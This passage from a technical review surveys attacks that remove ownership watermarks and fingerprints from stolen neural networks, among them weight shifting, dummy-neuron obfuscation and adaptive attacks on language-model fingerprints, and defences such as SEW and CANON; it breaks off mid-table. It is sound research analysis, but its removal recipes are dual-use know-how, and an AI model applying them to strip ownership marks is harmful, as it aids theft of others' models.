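1. The owner trains a model M, generates a secret marking key mk and a public verification key vk, and produces the marked model M̂.
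2. The attacker receives M̂ and vk, may ask for the correct label of any input, and returns a model M̃.
3. The attacker wins if M̃ is about as accurate as M and the check Verify(mk, vk, M̃) fails.

A watermark is unremovable if every attacker with a realistic running time has only a negligible chance of removing it, even when the attacker knows the algorithm and lacks only the marking key. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle, long used in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. An owner can replace a key more easily than an algorithm that other people have read about and copied.

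Yan and colleagues, however, assume the attacker would have to find out the algorithm, and consider this a weakness of the attack.

The two conventions suit different claims. A designer who claims that a scheme is robust should assume the attacker knows it, because a watermark that survives such an attacker will also survive one who doesn't. To show that a threat is practical, researchers should assume the attacker doesn't know the scheme, since every thief can use an attack that works without that knowledge. Problems start when researchers choose the assumption that favours their own work. Lukas and colleagues complain that many designers tested their schemes only against fairly weak attackers who didn't adapt to them. In the test of the robot-control watermark, by contrast, the attacker even had the owner's checking procedure.

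An attacker who doesn't know which scheme was used can guess, since only a limited number have been published. The guess doesn't have to be good if the countermeasure takes almost no effort and doesn't reduce accuracy. For example, shuffling the neurons of a layer takes so little effort that Lukas and colleagues added it to all their input preprocessing attacks. Guessing becomes less practical when each countermeasure takes training time or reduces accuracy, and when the attacker can't tell whether the last one worked.

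### What knowing the scheme was worth in the benchmark

Lukas and colleagues designed three attacks against particular schemes. None of them uses the owner's key.

The shuffling attack, called feature permutation, targeted DeepSigns. It removed that watermark on both datasets but none of the others. By knowing a single fact about DeepSigns, an attacker could remove its watermark with almost no utility loss, training or data.

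Weight shifting targets the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, in which the owner averages the filters of a layer and reads one bit from the sign of each of several weighted sums of that average. If an attacker reversed the sign of every filter, every bit would flip, but the network would stop working. Lukas and colleagues therefore make a milder change to each filter W_i:

W_i′ = W_i − λ₁W̄ − λ₂A,

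where W̄ is the average filter, A is random noise, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two changes. Apart from the noise, the new average is (1 − λ₁)W̄. With λ₁ = 1 the old average is gone and the owner reads only noise. A smaller λ₁ leaves the signs as they were but brings the sums closer to zero, so that the noise and some fine-tuning can flip them more easily. A λ₁ above 1 reverses all of them, which would be unwise, because a message with every bit wrong is as unlikely to arise by chance as a perfect one.

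The attack exploits the averaging step, which Uchida and colleagues had added so that shuffling the filters would not destroy the message. The average of many dissimilar filters tends to be small compared with any one of them, so subtracting it changes each filter only a little. Fine-tuning then restores most of the lost accuracy.

Weight shifting was the only attack on the weights that removed this watermark. An attacker who knew nothing about the scheme could still remove it by retraining or transfer learning, but both need more data and much more computation. Weight shifting also worked on schemes it was not designed for, removing DeepSigns on both datasets and the trigger set of Adi and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

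The third attack, smooth retraining, targets DAWN, which gives false answers to a small share of queries and later uses them as a trigger set. DAWN gives similar inputs the same answer, so repeating a query doesn't help, but a cropped or flipped copy of an image often doesn't get the false answer. The attacker therefore queries several altered copies of each image, averages the answers, and trains a new network on the averages. Smooth retraining was the only single attack that removed DAWN on CIFAR-10, though ordinary retraining was enough on ImageNet.

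An attack designed for one type of watermark may still fail to remove it. Lukas and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse and regularization, two attacks meant for watermarks that rely on a secret trigger, often only weakened those watermarks.

### One attack for all eleven schemes

In their benchmark, Lukas and colleagues also looked for a "dominant" attack, one that removes every watermark, because an attacker who had one would not need to find out which scheme the owner chose.

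Transfer learning came closest, failing on ImageNet only against Blackmarks and the noise watermark. The paper is inconsistent about CIFAR-10. The text describes transfer learning as dominant, but the results table lists DAWN as surviving it. The table's result agrees with the statement that only smooth retraining removed DAWN on CIFAR-10.

Transfer learning followed by label smoothing removed all eleven watermarks on both datasets.

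Some of these removals succeeded simply because the attacker's downloaded network had a different architecture from the owner's. An owner who wrote a message into one layer can read it only from a layer of the same shape. Lukas and colleagues count the watermark as removed in such cases because the owner's check no longer applies.

The combined attack uses data and computation in place of knowledge of the scheme. It may still require some knowledge, since the benchmark's rules let the attacker adjust the attack's settings to the scheme the owner chose. An attacker who didn't know the scheme would have to pick one group of settings and hope it worked.

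### Attacks without the trigger set

In 2019, Shafieinejad and colleagues replied directly to the unremovability game, arguing that an attacker could win it with less information than the rules allow. Their attacks use neither correct labels nor knowledge of the watermark type, and one doesn't use the model's weights.

In the black-box attack, the attacker sends 20,000 to 30,000 images from the same field to the marked model and trains a new network on the answers. In the white-box attack, the attacker starts from the stolen weights, trains with a strong penalty on large weights until the watermark fades, and then fine-tunes the model to recover its accuracy. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

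| Watermark | Training the marked model | Black-box attack | Watermark left after black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text stamped on pictures | 166 minutes | 244 minutes | 8.1% | 20 minutes |
| Noise pattern | 178 minutes | 208 minutes | 3.4% | 20 minutes |
| Abstract images | 112 minutes | 158 minutes | 20% | 33 minutes |

The times for the white-box attack are how long it took to reach the same accuracy as the black-box attack. Having the weights therefore saved 79% to 92% of the time, so access to the model can matter more than knowledge of the watermark. The 20% left in the last black-box test is above the threshold of about 15% that Lukas and colleagues later measured for this kind of watermark, so by their standard the owner could still have proved the theft.

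The white-box experiments ended the penalty stage when watermark accuracy had fallen to about 10%, which only someone with the trigger set can measure. A real attacker would have to guess when to stop, and could leave part of the watermark in place by stopping too early, or waste time and perhaps reduce the model's accuracy by continuing too long.

As a remedy, Shafieinejad and colleagues suggest a classifier that inspects a network's weights and activations to decide whether it carries a watermark. They trained one on 294 marked and unmarked networks for recognising handwritten digits, and it classified all 33 test networks correctly. But to build such a classifier, the attacker needs correct labels, the owner's embedding method and enough computation to train many accurate models for the same task. Detecting a watermark this way therefore requires knowledge of the scheme, which the removal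 attacks were supposed to do without. Shafieinejad and colleagues propose that a third party could offer detection as a service, which would at least spread the effort over many attackers.

Aiken, Kim and Woo (2020), in *Neural Network Laundering*, also describe an attacker with "no prior knowledge of the structure of the watermark". This attacker doesn't know whether there is a watermark, but assumes there is, and has the weights and a small set of labelled images. The first step is to reconstruct a trigger. The attacker looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ such that the altered image

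x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

falls into a given class whatever the ordinary image x was, and keeps the mask as small as possible. The attacker then resets the neurons that respond much more strongly to the altered images than to ordinary ones, and retrains the network with correct labels on the altered images.

The formula assumes that the watermark is a pattern laid over an ordinary picture and always leads to the same class. This assumption fits a stamp well but a set of unrelated images badly. With about 36 images per class from CIFAR-10, the attack reduced watermark accuracy from 100% to 1.4% for stamped text and to 0.5% for a noise pattern. It also lowered the model's accuracy by 2.6 and 4.9 points, respectively. Watermarks made of unrelated images were harder to remove consistently, and their accuracy varied widely when Aiken and colleagues repeated the procedure.

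After one round, the network still gave the owner's label to 16% of the unrelated images used as the watermark. Aiken and colleagues count this as removal because an unmarked network had given that label to as many as 52% of these images at some point in its training. Under the threshold of about 15% that Lukas and colleagues measured for the same scheme, the watermark would have narrowly survived.

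The trigger set of Adi and colleagues consists of abstract images with many different labels. Against this set, the attack used 18 times as much data and reset only the deeper half of the network, which left 7% of the watermark. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points if the owner had embedded the watermark after training, and by 7.1 points if during training.

The attacker here does not know the owner's scheme, but the attack's design relies on knowledge of a family of schemes, so an owner who chooses one outside that family is better protected. Neural Dehydration depends less on this knowledge because it first tests the stolen model for signs that all the trigger images share one label.

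### When "watermark-agnostic" includes data

An attack is usually called watermark-agnostic if the attacker doesn't need to know which scheme the owner used. In *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use the term for an attacker who doesn't know the scheme or the type of watermark, and who also has no access to the original training samples or their distribution.

Under this definition, an attack that requires no knowledge of the watermark is still not agnostic if it uses in-distribution photographs. Guo and colleagues therefore describe the attacks of Shafieinejad and colleagues as not watermark-agnostic. Using that label in an attack budget would count the same images twice, once under dataset access and once under knowledge of the scheme.

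Their descriptions of the older attacks are also too harsh. They write that Shafieinejad and colleagues need original training samples, but that attack uses separate images from the same field. The older paper's results section is loosely worded on this point, which may explain the mistake. They also write that Aiken and colleagues require the entire training dataset, but the main experiments used 0.6% of it. Their criticism of REFIT is fairer, because the attacker does have to know the type of watermark to choose good settings.

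Guo and colleagues propose an attack that alters every input before it reaches the model. The attacker enlarges the image, smooths the pixels along randomly chosen rows and columns, slightly rotates, shifts and bends the image, and shrinks it again. Ordinary images remain recognisable, but the model tends not to give its memorised response to an altered trigger image. The attacker also fine-tunes the model on images altered in the same way and labelled with the model's own predictions, so that the model adapts to the alterations.

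The attack used the same settings for all four types of watermark tested, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on knowing the scheme. The evidence that it needs no in-distribution data is weaker, because the models were fine-tuned on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

An owner who knows about an attacker's general method can make it somewhat less effective. Guo and colleagues suggest altering the trigger images in similar ways while embedding the watermark, so that the model learns to recognise them after such changes. They report that this makes existing watermarks considerably more robust.

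### SEW: making approximate keys useless

Attackers without the key often reconstruct a similar pattern that also triggers the watermark. Qiu and colleagues call such patterns approximate keys and designed SEW to reduce their number.

They first measure how far a key can change before it stops working. Starting from the true key, they add random noise with standard deviation σ and adjust σ repeatedly:

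σ ← σ + η · (p_target − p_other),

where η sets the step size, p_target is the probability the model gives to the owner's label, and p_other is the highest probability it gives to any other label. While the key still works, the bracket is positive and the noise grows. It settles at the point where the model is undecided. A small final σ means that the model reacts only to patterns very close to the true key, which Qiu and colleagues call high specificity.

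To embed the watermark, the owner trains the network on three groups of images. Ordinary images have their correct labels, images with the true key have the owner's label, and an equal number of images with a noisy copy of the key have their correct labels. The network learns from the last group to ignore inexact copies of the key.

The noise level σ in these copies must be neither too low nor too high. In a test with σ = 0.01, the network barely distinguished the copies from the true key, and only 53% of the watermark was readable afterwards. With σ = 1, the copies were so unlike the key that the network learned little from them. SEW therefore recalculates σ every 100 training steps, which slows training by about 1.5%.

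On CIFAR-10, with a random patch of 6 × 6 pixels as the key, this lowered the tolerated noise from 0.357 to 0.036. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, and the owner could still read the whole watermark. Qiu and colleagues calculate that the space of approximate keys shrank by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰. That factor is less impressive than it sounds, because the patch consists of 108 numbers, so making the radius ten times smaller divides the volume by about 10¹⁰⁸, and an attacker doesn't search this space at random.

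The attacks are better evidence. Three of the six, Neural Dehydration, MOTH and FeatureRE, reconstruct or unlearn approximate keys. MOTH and FeatureRE were developed against malicious backdoors. The table shows how much of each watermark remained on CIFAR-10, with the tolerated noise for comparison.

| Watermark | Tolerated noise | Neural Dehydration | MOTH | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEW's patch without the near misses | 0.357 | 3% | 8% | 8% |
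| SEW | 0.036 | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Content (a stamp) | 0.351 | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Exponential Weighting | 0.114 | 89% | 63% | 98% |
| Adi and colleagues | 0.066 | 15% | 76% | 97% |
| ISSBA (a different trigger for each image) | 0.037 | 4% | 79% | 86% |

The first two rows are strong evidence for the explanation, because their watermarks differ only in the training on near misses. The other rows fit it less well. ISSBA tolerates almost as little noise as SEW, but Neural Dehydration removed it almost completely. Exponential Weighting tolerates three times as much and mostly survived. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that other features of a scheme matter too, and specificity alone doesn't predict the outcome.

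Neural Cleanse, the fourth attack, recovered patterns from the SEW model that looked much like those it recovered from an unmarked model, so the attacker had nothing useful to unlearn. The remaining two attacks, fine-tuning alone and pruning combined with fine-tuning, weakened the watermark only at settings that had already badly damaged the model's accuracy.

These attackers know that a watermark exists but don't adapt to SEW. Qiu and colleagues consider an attacker who does adapt. Because the model reacts only to a very precise key, this attacker can try to spoil the key by adding noise to every incoming image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 lowered watermark accuracy from 100% to 15%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 93% to 63%, too large a loss for a thief to accept.

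However, random noise is a crude choice. Guo and colleagues' resizing and bending leave ordinary pictures recognisable and might well disturb a 6 × 6 patch that has to match closely, but the evaluation didn't include them. It also left out model extraction, which Qiu and colleagues consider too resource-intensive for an attacker who already has the weights. Their results show that SEW withstands attackers who search for the key, but are much weaker evidence that it withstands attackers who read the paper and design a new attack.

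### Adaptive tests of language-model fingerprints

Researchers have recently run more tests on language models in which the attacker knows the scheme. Most of this work concerns fingerprints, which can be either features an owner finds in an existing model or secret responses the owner trains into it. The trained responses work much like a trigger set.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the method is public and that the attacker has the weights but doesn't know the random choices the owner used to generate the fingerprint. The attacker runs the model as a service, and the owner can only query it. The paper also assumes that the attacker has no other model of equal quality, since an attacker who had one wouldn't need this model.

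Designers had mostly tested these fingerprints against ordinary changes such as fine-tuning and merging with other models. Nasery and colleagues looked instead for weaknesses in the design. Some checks require a word-for-word reply, and models tend to assign unusually high probability to replies they have memorised. Some secret queries look unlike anything a customer would write. Other fingerprints leave a statistical pattern that also appears in ordinary answers.

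They adapted attacks to these weaknesses and tried them on ten fingerprinting methods. All of the owner's queries failed for eight of the methods, and 94% failed for a ninth. The model stayed useful to ordinary customers. The tenth method, which uses a text watermark as a fingerprint, was more robust, and 65% of its queries failed. An owner who can send many queries might still be able to prove ownership from the other 35%, provided that unrelated models rarely pass the same test.

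Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, report a more favourable result. Their fingerprint, TrFP, requires no change to the model, but the owner must be able to read the suspect model's internal activations. The owner feeds 200 private texts, called probes, into both models and records how the internal state h changes from layer to layer. One of the three measurements is the relative size of each change,

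ρ = ‖h_next − h‖ / ‖h‖.

The other two are the difference in ρ between neighbouring layers and the total distance from the starting state. All of them depend only on lengths, which don't change when an attacker reorders the neurons, so the reordering attack that defeats DeepSigns has no effect here. If the two sets of measurements have a similarity of at least 0.5, the owner concludes that one model derives from the other. Related models scored 0.89 on average and unrelated ones 0.25.

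In Tang and colleagues' adaptive test, the attacker knows the whole procedure but not the owner's probes. The attacker collects 200 texts as substitute probes and fine-tunes the model to lower the similarity on them while keeping its language ability. Tang and colleagues tested two models at several attack strengths. The similarity quickly fell towards −1, the lowest possible value, on the substitute probes, but stayed above 0.5 throughout on the owner's probes. Stronger attacks mainly made the model worse.

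This is the result to hope for under Kerckhoffs's principle, since the secrecy of the probes alone protected the fingerprint. But the attacker's texts had little in common with the owner's, because the attacker used questions that test factual accuracy and the owner used texts from a collection about toxic language. An attacker with a larger and more varied collection might do better, and Tang and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work. Because the fingerprint depends on the secrecy of the probes, an owner who reveals them in a dispute should expect the next thief to train against them, and will need new ones.

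## An attack that costs almost nothing on all four counts, and how it was reversed

Most removal attacks do better on one of the four counts by doing worse on another. Pruning needs no data but damages the model, and extraction needs no knowledge of the scheme but requires a lot of data and computation. Yan and colleagues tried to do well on all four with neural structural obfuscation, which adds neurons to the stolen network that don't change its outputs but stop the owner from reading a white-box watermark. The attack doesn't work against black-box watermarks, because the owner checks those from the model's outputs.

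### Neurons that change nothing

A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by an incoming weight and adds up the results. In most image models it then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The result goes to every neuron in the next layer, multiplied each time by an outgoing weight. Yan and colleagues call added neurons "dummy neurons" if the enlarged network f′ gives the same output as the original network f for every input x:

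f′(x) = f(x).

In the simplest dummy neurons, the incoming or outgoing weights are all zero. An owner can easily spot and delete these, so Yan and colleagues also built dummy neurons with weights of ordinary size. They relied on the fact that neurons with identical incoming weights always produce identical outputs.

In NeuronClique, the attacker adds d such neurons and chooses outgoing weights that sum to zero:

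v₁ + v₂ + … + v_d = 0.

If three added neurons have outgoing weights of 0.7, −0.4 and −0.3, and each produces an output of 2, the next layer receives 1.4 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 0 from them.

In NeuronSplit, the attacker replaces an existing neuron with d + 1 copies, whose outgoing weights sum to the weight w that they replace:

v₁ + v₂ + … + v_{d+1} = w.

For example, the attacker can split an outgoing weight of 0.8 into 0.5 and 0.3. If the original neuron outputs 2, it contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the next layer. The two copies together also contribute 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6.

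A neuron has a separate outgoing weight for each neuron in the next layer, and the copies' weights must add up to the original weight in each case. If the neuron in the example also had a weight of −0.2 to a second neuron, the copies could use 0.1 and −0.3 there. The attacker can pick the outgoing weights of all but one copy at random, then set the last copy's weights to make up the difference. In a convolutional layer, each filter acts as a neuron and each weight is a small grid of numbers, but the sums work the same way.

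Making a group of dummy neurons takes some random numbers and a little arithmetic. The attacker needs no training, data or knowledge of the watermark, and can attack every layer the same way without knowing which one carries the message. They need to know how the layers connect, but anyone who has the model can find that out.

### Why the owner can no longer read the message

In Uchida and colleagues' experiment, the average filter was a list of 576 numbers, a 3 × 3 grid for each of 64 input channels, so the owner's secret matrix had 576 columns. Each input channel comes from one neuron in the previous layer. If an attacker adds three neurons to that layer, an increase of less than 5%, the list grows to 3 × 3 × 67 = 603 numbers. The owner can't multiply it by the secret matrix, and the check stops with an error.

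That alone would be a weak result, since an owner could trim the list to the right length. Yan and colleagues found that eight of the nine schemes they tested had no procedure for this, and added one that deletes the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer is back to its original size.

Trimming removes neurons whose weights are zero, but it can't reliably identify the others. If the owner deletes a genuine neuron by mistake, the numbers after it shift and line up with the wrong columns of the matrix. If the owner deletes one half of a split neuron, the remaining half has a weight of 0.5 instead of the 0.8 needed for the message.

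### Results on nine schemes

Some of the nine schemes keep the message in the weights and others in the activations. Two "passport" schemes also test whether the model still works when the owner inserts secret normalisation layers. The owner's message was "this is my signature" in every scheme.

Yan and colleagues measured the damage as a bit error rate (BER), the share of message bits the owner reads wrongly. An unrelated model should have a BER of about 50%. If the BER is above the decision threshold in the last column of the table, the owner can no longer prove the theft.

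| Scheme | Where the message is | Model quality before | Model quality after | BER threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Average filter of a layer | 91.55% | 91.55% | 43.86% |
| RIGA | Weights, read by a small neural network | 95.90% | 95.90% | 42.74% |
| IPR-GAN | Signs of normalisation weights | 54.33 (FID) | 54.33 | 41.96% |
| Greedy Residuals | Largest values in a layer | 55.05% | 55.05% | 43.77% |
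| Lottery | Pattern of pruned weights | 66.40% | 66.40% | 34.50% |
| DeepSigns | Activations | 89.94% | 89.94% | 42.68% |
| IPR-IC | Hidden state of a captioning model | 72.06 (BLEU-1) | 72.06 | 46.22% |
| DeepIPR | Passport layers | 67.94% | 67.94% | 46.26% |
| Passport-Aware | Passport layers | 74.78% | 74.78% | 45.79% |

The model quality is the same before and after the attack because the two identities guarantee it.

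To compare the schemes, Yan and colleagues rescaled each BER x by its threshold θ, so that every scheme has a threshold of 50%:

S(x; θ) = min(1, (0.5/θ) · x).

For the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, a BER of 50%, the chance level, rescales to 0.5/0.4386 × 50% = 57%. In most cases, adding fewer than 5% dummy neurons raised the rescaled BER above 50%, even when the owner trimmed the layers first.

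The attack defeated all nine checks as published, but Lottery's needed only a simple repair. Lottery's message is a QR code, and adding 1% of neurons made it unreadable under the published check. The watermark remained robust once the owner handled the change of size. For DeepIPR, Yan and colleagues illustrate the attack with 50% added neurons, which raised the BER to 51.25% and turned the signature into random symbols.

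The bit error rate for RIGA rose to 76.04%, which is no cleaner a removal than 50%, because reversing every bit would recover 76% of the message. That recovery may be weak evidence that the watermark survived, since RIGA's reader is a trained network and could produce much the same output for any unfamiliar weights.

### Scrambling the weights without adding neurons

Largely the same team had already attacked these nine schemes without changing the network's size. *And Then There Were None* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2022) combined three "invariant neuron transforms", which change the network's weights but not its output.

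The first reorders the neurons in a layer and reorders the next layer's weights to match. The second multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number λ and divides its outgoing weights by λ. This works because ReLU(λz) = λ · ReLU(z). With λ = 2, for example, an incoming weight of 0.6 becomes 1.2 and an outgoing weight of 0.8 becomes 0.4, so their product stays 0.48.

The third flips signs. It requires a batch normalisation layer, which turns a neuron's total w·x + b into

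γ · (w·x + b − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned numbers. If the attacker reverses the signs of γ, w, b and μ together, the two minus signs cancel and the result stays the same.

The table gives the BER after each transform alone and after all three. It was 0% for every scheme before the attack.

| Scheme | Rescaling | Reordering | Sign flips | All three |
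|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 46.9% | 54.4% | 66.3% | 50.6% |
| RIGA | 44.2% | 33.7% | 52.0% | 49.8% |
| IPR-GAN | 0% | 46.9% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Greedy Residuals | 2.7% | 47.7% | 52.0% | 52.3% |
| Lottery | 0% | 48.4% | 0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSigns | 47.5% | 51.9% | 59.4% | 50.6% |
| IPR-IC | 0% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| DeepIPR | 48.3% | 50.4% | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| Passport-Aware | 22.1% | 50.5% | 44.8% | 51.7% |

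Reordering accounted for most of the attack's effect. By the thresholds in the previous table, reordering alone would have removed the watermark in every scheme except RIGA. Rescaling had no effect on three schemes, including IPR-GAN, where the owner reads only the signs of certain weights.

Reordering defeated the scheme of Uchida and colleagues even though they average the watermarked layer's filters so that their order doesn't matter. The average protects only against reordering that layer. If the attacker reorders the previous layer, the input channels inside every filter change places, and so do the numbers in the averaged list.

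The 2022 attack takes a few matrix multiplications and, like adding dummy neurons, needs no data or knowledge of the scheme. Owners could still run most of their checks on the scrambled model, but the watermark they extracted would be meaningless.

### Was the watermark removed?

Both attacks stop the owner from reading the message without destroying the weights that contain it. NeuronClique leaves all of the original neurons in the network, and the pieces NeuronSplit creates still add up to the original weights. Anyone who knew what the attacker did could undo it exactly. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the values themselves.

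Researchers have found ways to undo reordering. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) describes secret inputs that make the neurons respond in a recognisable way, so the owner can put the neurons back in order. *Find the Lady* (2023) reports a method that realigns a shuffled network so the owner can read the watermark of Uchida and colleagues again.

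Another approach is to write the message in a form that reordering doesn't change. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) presents a watermark in the frequency components of a layer's filters. In AlexNet models trained on four image datasets, the owner could still detect the watermark every time after those filters were randomly shuffled.

Dummy neurons are harder to undo because the owner must identify the genuine neurons as well as their order. Yan and colleagues considered three defenders, each with more knowledge than the last.

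A partially knowledgeable defender, who knows that the model may contain dummy neurons but not how the attacker made them, can look for neurons with unusual weights. In tests, two standard methods for finding outliers were more likely to catch dummy neurons with zero weights than those made by NeuronSplit, whose weights resemble those of genuine neurons.

A skilled defender knows the attack in full but doesn't have the original model. Starting from the first layer, the defender looks for neurons whose incoming weights are proportional to each other, merges them, adds up their outgoing weights and deletes any group whose outgoing weights cancel out. This removed all the dummy neurons, but the rescaled BER stayed between 51.8% and 62.4% across the nine schemes, so the owner still couldn't prove ownership.

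The message remains unreadable because the full attack also reorders and rescales the neurons, and merging doesn't restore the original scale. Suppose a neuron's incoming weight vector had length 2 and its outgoing weight was 0.8. Merging changes the length to 1 and the outgoing weight to 1.6. The repaired neuron has the same effect on the network's output as the original, but the owner wrote the message using the original outgoing weight of 0.8.

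A fully knowledgeable defender also has the original marked model and can compare it with the attacked network to recover the order and scale of the neurons. Yan and colleagues accept that this defender can read the watermark again with some extra computation, but they give no experimental figures.

This concession matters a great deal, because an owner who trained a model would normally have kept a copy. Yan and colleagues justify leaving that copy out on the grounds that the verifier in existing watermarking protocols commonly doesn't have the original. An owner may also be reluctant to hand a valuable model to a court or an outside expert, but most could probably produce it in a serious dispute.

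Yan and colleagues' test of DEEPJUDGE, a tool that detects copies without a watermark, also shows how useful the original model is. Four of the tool's six measures compare the suspect model's internal outputs with the original's, and a small distance indicates a copy. After the owner had corrected for the change in size, zero-weight neurons and NeuronClique pushed all four distances above the tool's thresholds, so the copy escaped detection. With NeuronSplit, all four stayed below the thresholds, including one distance of 0.03 against a threshold of 1.79. Yan and colleagues present the test as a failure of DEEPJUDGE, but their NeuronSplit results suggest it can detect a copy after that attack.

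### CANON: recovering the original layout

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, built a complete recovery procedure called CANON. The attack adds dummy neurons without reducing the network's utility because they leave its output unchanged. To do this, they must cancel out or add up to a genuine neuron, which leaves a pattern that a defender can look for and that CANON exploits.

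The defender runs the suspect model on probe inputs, which can be synthetic or public images, and records how strongly each neuron responds. Neurons that are active on exactly the same probes go into one group. Within each group, CANON checks whether one neuron's response is always the same multiple of another's, as it would be for rescaled copies.

It then combines the outgoing weights w_j of the matching neurons into

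w′ = Σ_j α_j w_j,

where α_j is the response of neuron j relative to the one that CANON keeps. For the split neuron with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, both values of α are 1 and the sum is 0.8, so CANON merges the copies into one neuron with that weight. For the NeuronClique example, the sum is 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0, and CANON deletes the whole group. It does so only if the sum is close to zero for every later layer that uses these neurons.

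Modern networks make this harder. In a ResNet, shortcuts add the output of one layer to that of a later one, so the neurons in both have to be in the same order. Other networks join the outputs of several branches side by side. CANON traces these connections and applies each correction to all the layers it affects.

Jiang and colleagues tested CANON on the same nine schemes in four types of image network trained on MNIST, and in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They attacked the models by adding dummy neurons (zero-weight, NeuronClique, NeuronSplit or a mixture) and by reordering and rescaling neurons. They added 20% or 50% dummy neurons on MNIST and up to 100% on CIFAR-100. CANON restored verification in every case without changing the model's accuracy. When run on unattacked watermarked models, it did not change their structure.

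However, the success depends on the original model. After removing the dummy neurons, the owner matches each remaining neuron to one in a clean copy, allowing for changes of order and scale. If all of them match, the model passes. Jiang and colleagues also report how much of the message the owner can read without this comparison. These are the results for ResNet-18 on MNIST with 20% of neurons added by NeuronClique, as the share of the message read correctly:

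| Scheme | After the attack | After CANON, with the original | After CANON, without the original | Without the original, if the attacker did not reorder or rescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 53% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| RIGA | 45% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| IPR-GAN | 57% | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| Greedy Residuals | 48% | 100% | 50% | 51% |
| Lottery | 50% | 100% | 48% | 51% |
| DeepSigns | 55% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
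| IPR-IC | 48% | 100% | 53% | 93% |
| DeepIPR | 41% | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| Passport-Aware | 57% | 100% | 52% | 100% |

Without the original model, the owner could read only the RIGA watermark, and the other eight stayed near chance. CANON can find and delete the dummy neurons without the original, but the owner usually needs it to read the message afterwards, so the paper's description of CANON as not requiring the original model is only partly true. The results agree with those of Yan and colleagues, whose skilled defender also removed the dummy neurons and still couldn't read anything.

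The last column shows that reordering and rescaling cause much of the owner's difficulty in reading the message. When the attacker skipped both, the owner could read at least 93% of it for seven of the nine schemes. With NeuronSplit, however, the owner could read between 55% and 63% for every scheme except RIGA, even without deliberate reordering or rescaling.

Once the owner has matched the suspect's weights to the original, the watermark adds little to the proof of copying. The weights in the watermarked layers matched with a relative error of 0.0000, which would almost never happen with an independently trained network. But a match doesn't show which party had the model first. The watermark can still help establish that, especially if the owner registered the message in advance.

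CANON also assumes that software can trace the path of data through the network and that the defender can run the model on probes. It rewrites convolutional and fully connected layers, with restrictions on convolutions that process channels in separate groups. It doesn't carry reordering or merging across layers that mix channels in other ways, such as attention and layer normalisation. Large language models consist mostly of blocks containing these two kinds of layer, so success on small image classifiers is weak evidence that CANON would work on these models.

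It also assumes that the attacker leaves the model's output unchanged. Fine-tuning the model after adding dummy neurons could make the copies diverge, and CANON might no longer recognise them. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this combination, which would require training and usually data, unlike adding dummy neurons alone. Nor did they test the newer obfuscation attack in Pegoraro, Segna and colleagues' *DeepEclipse*, which was designed to remove white-box watermarks.

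### Costs that the four dimensions miss

Neural structural obfuscation needs no training and no data, so it looks better than fine-tuning on the four measures. But these measures leave out permanence, and an owner with the original model can reverse the obfuscation. A thief might reasonably prefer fine-tuning if it erased the message for good. An attack budget that included permanence would have to specify what the defender has, because an owner can read the message in an obfuscated model only with the original model.

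The budget also leaves out the defender's recovery time. CANON typically took around ten seconds, and in most cases well under a minute, on a server with two Tesla V100 graphics cards. Mixtures of several kinds of dummy neuron took longest. An owner needs to run it only once per disputed model, and a minute of computation is trivial compared with the effort of obtaining the suspect's weights through a court. The time would grow with the size of the network, the number of probes and the number of added neurons, so a much larger model could take much longer.

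The attacker, meanwhile, has to run a larger network for as long as the pirated service operates. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues measured this cost, but the second paper contains a formula from which it can be estimated. If the attacker adds a share ρ of neurons to every layer, a layer in the middle of the network has 1 + ρ times as many inputs and 1 + ρ times as many outputs. Its number of weights therefore grows by a factor of

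(1 + ρ)².

Such a layer grows by about 10% if a thief adds 5% more neurons, by 44% at 20%, and to more than twice its size at 50%. Computation per query grows at roughly the same rate. The thief might hardly notice the increase at 5%, but at 50% the bill for a popular service could soon exceed the cost of a short fine-tuning run. The 2022 attack avoids this expense because it adds no neurons, although an owner with the original model could presumably reverse it too.

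## Using budgets to compare attacks

A thief choosing between dummy neurons and fine-tuning has to weigh the cost of running a larger network against the cost of a training run. Some researchers try to simplify such comparisons with a table that grades the main kinds of attack on a few criteria. Their tables don't all use the same criteria, and they sometimes give the same kind of attack different grades on the same criterion.

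### The published budget tables

Yan and colleagues grade attacks on utility loss, training cost, dataset access and watermark knowledge. *MIRA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of *Neural Dehydration*, leaves out training cost and adds "removal ineffectiveness", meaning that the attack fails to remove the watermark or removes only part of it. Qiu and colleagues include training cost but replace watermark knowledge with access to the model.

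Lukas and colleagues list the access and data that each attack in their benchmark requires, and measure utility loss and running time experimentally, but they don't combine these in a single budget table. In their main comparison, every attacker knows the watermarking scheme, so the attacks don't differ in that part of the budget.

| Cost | Yan and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Lukas and colleagues |
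|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility loss | Graded | Graded | Graded | Measured |
| Training cost | Graded | – | Graded | Measured |
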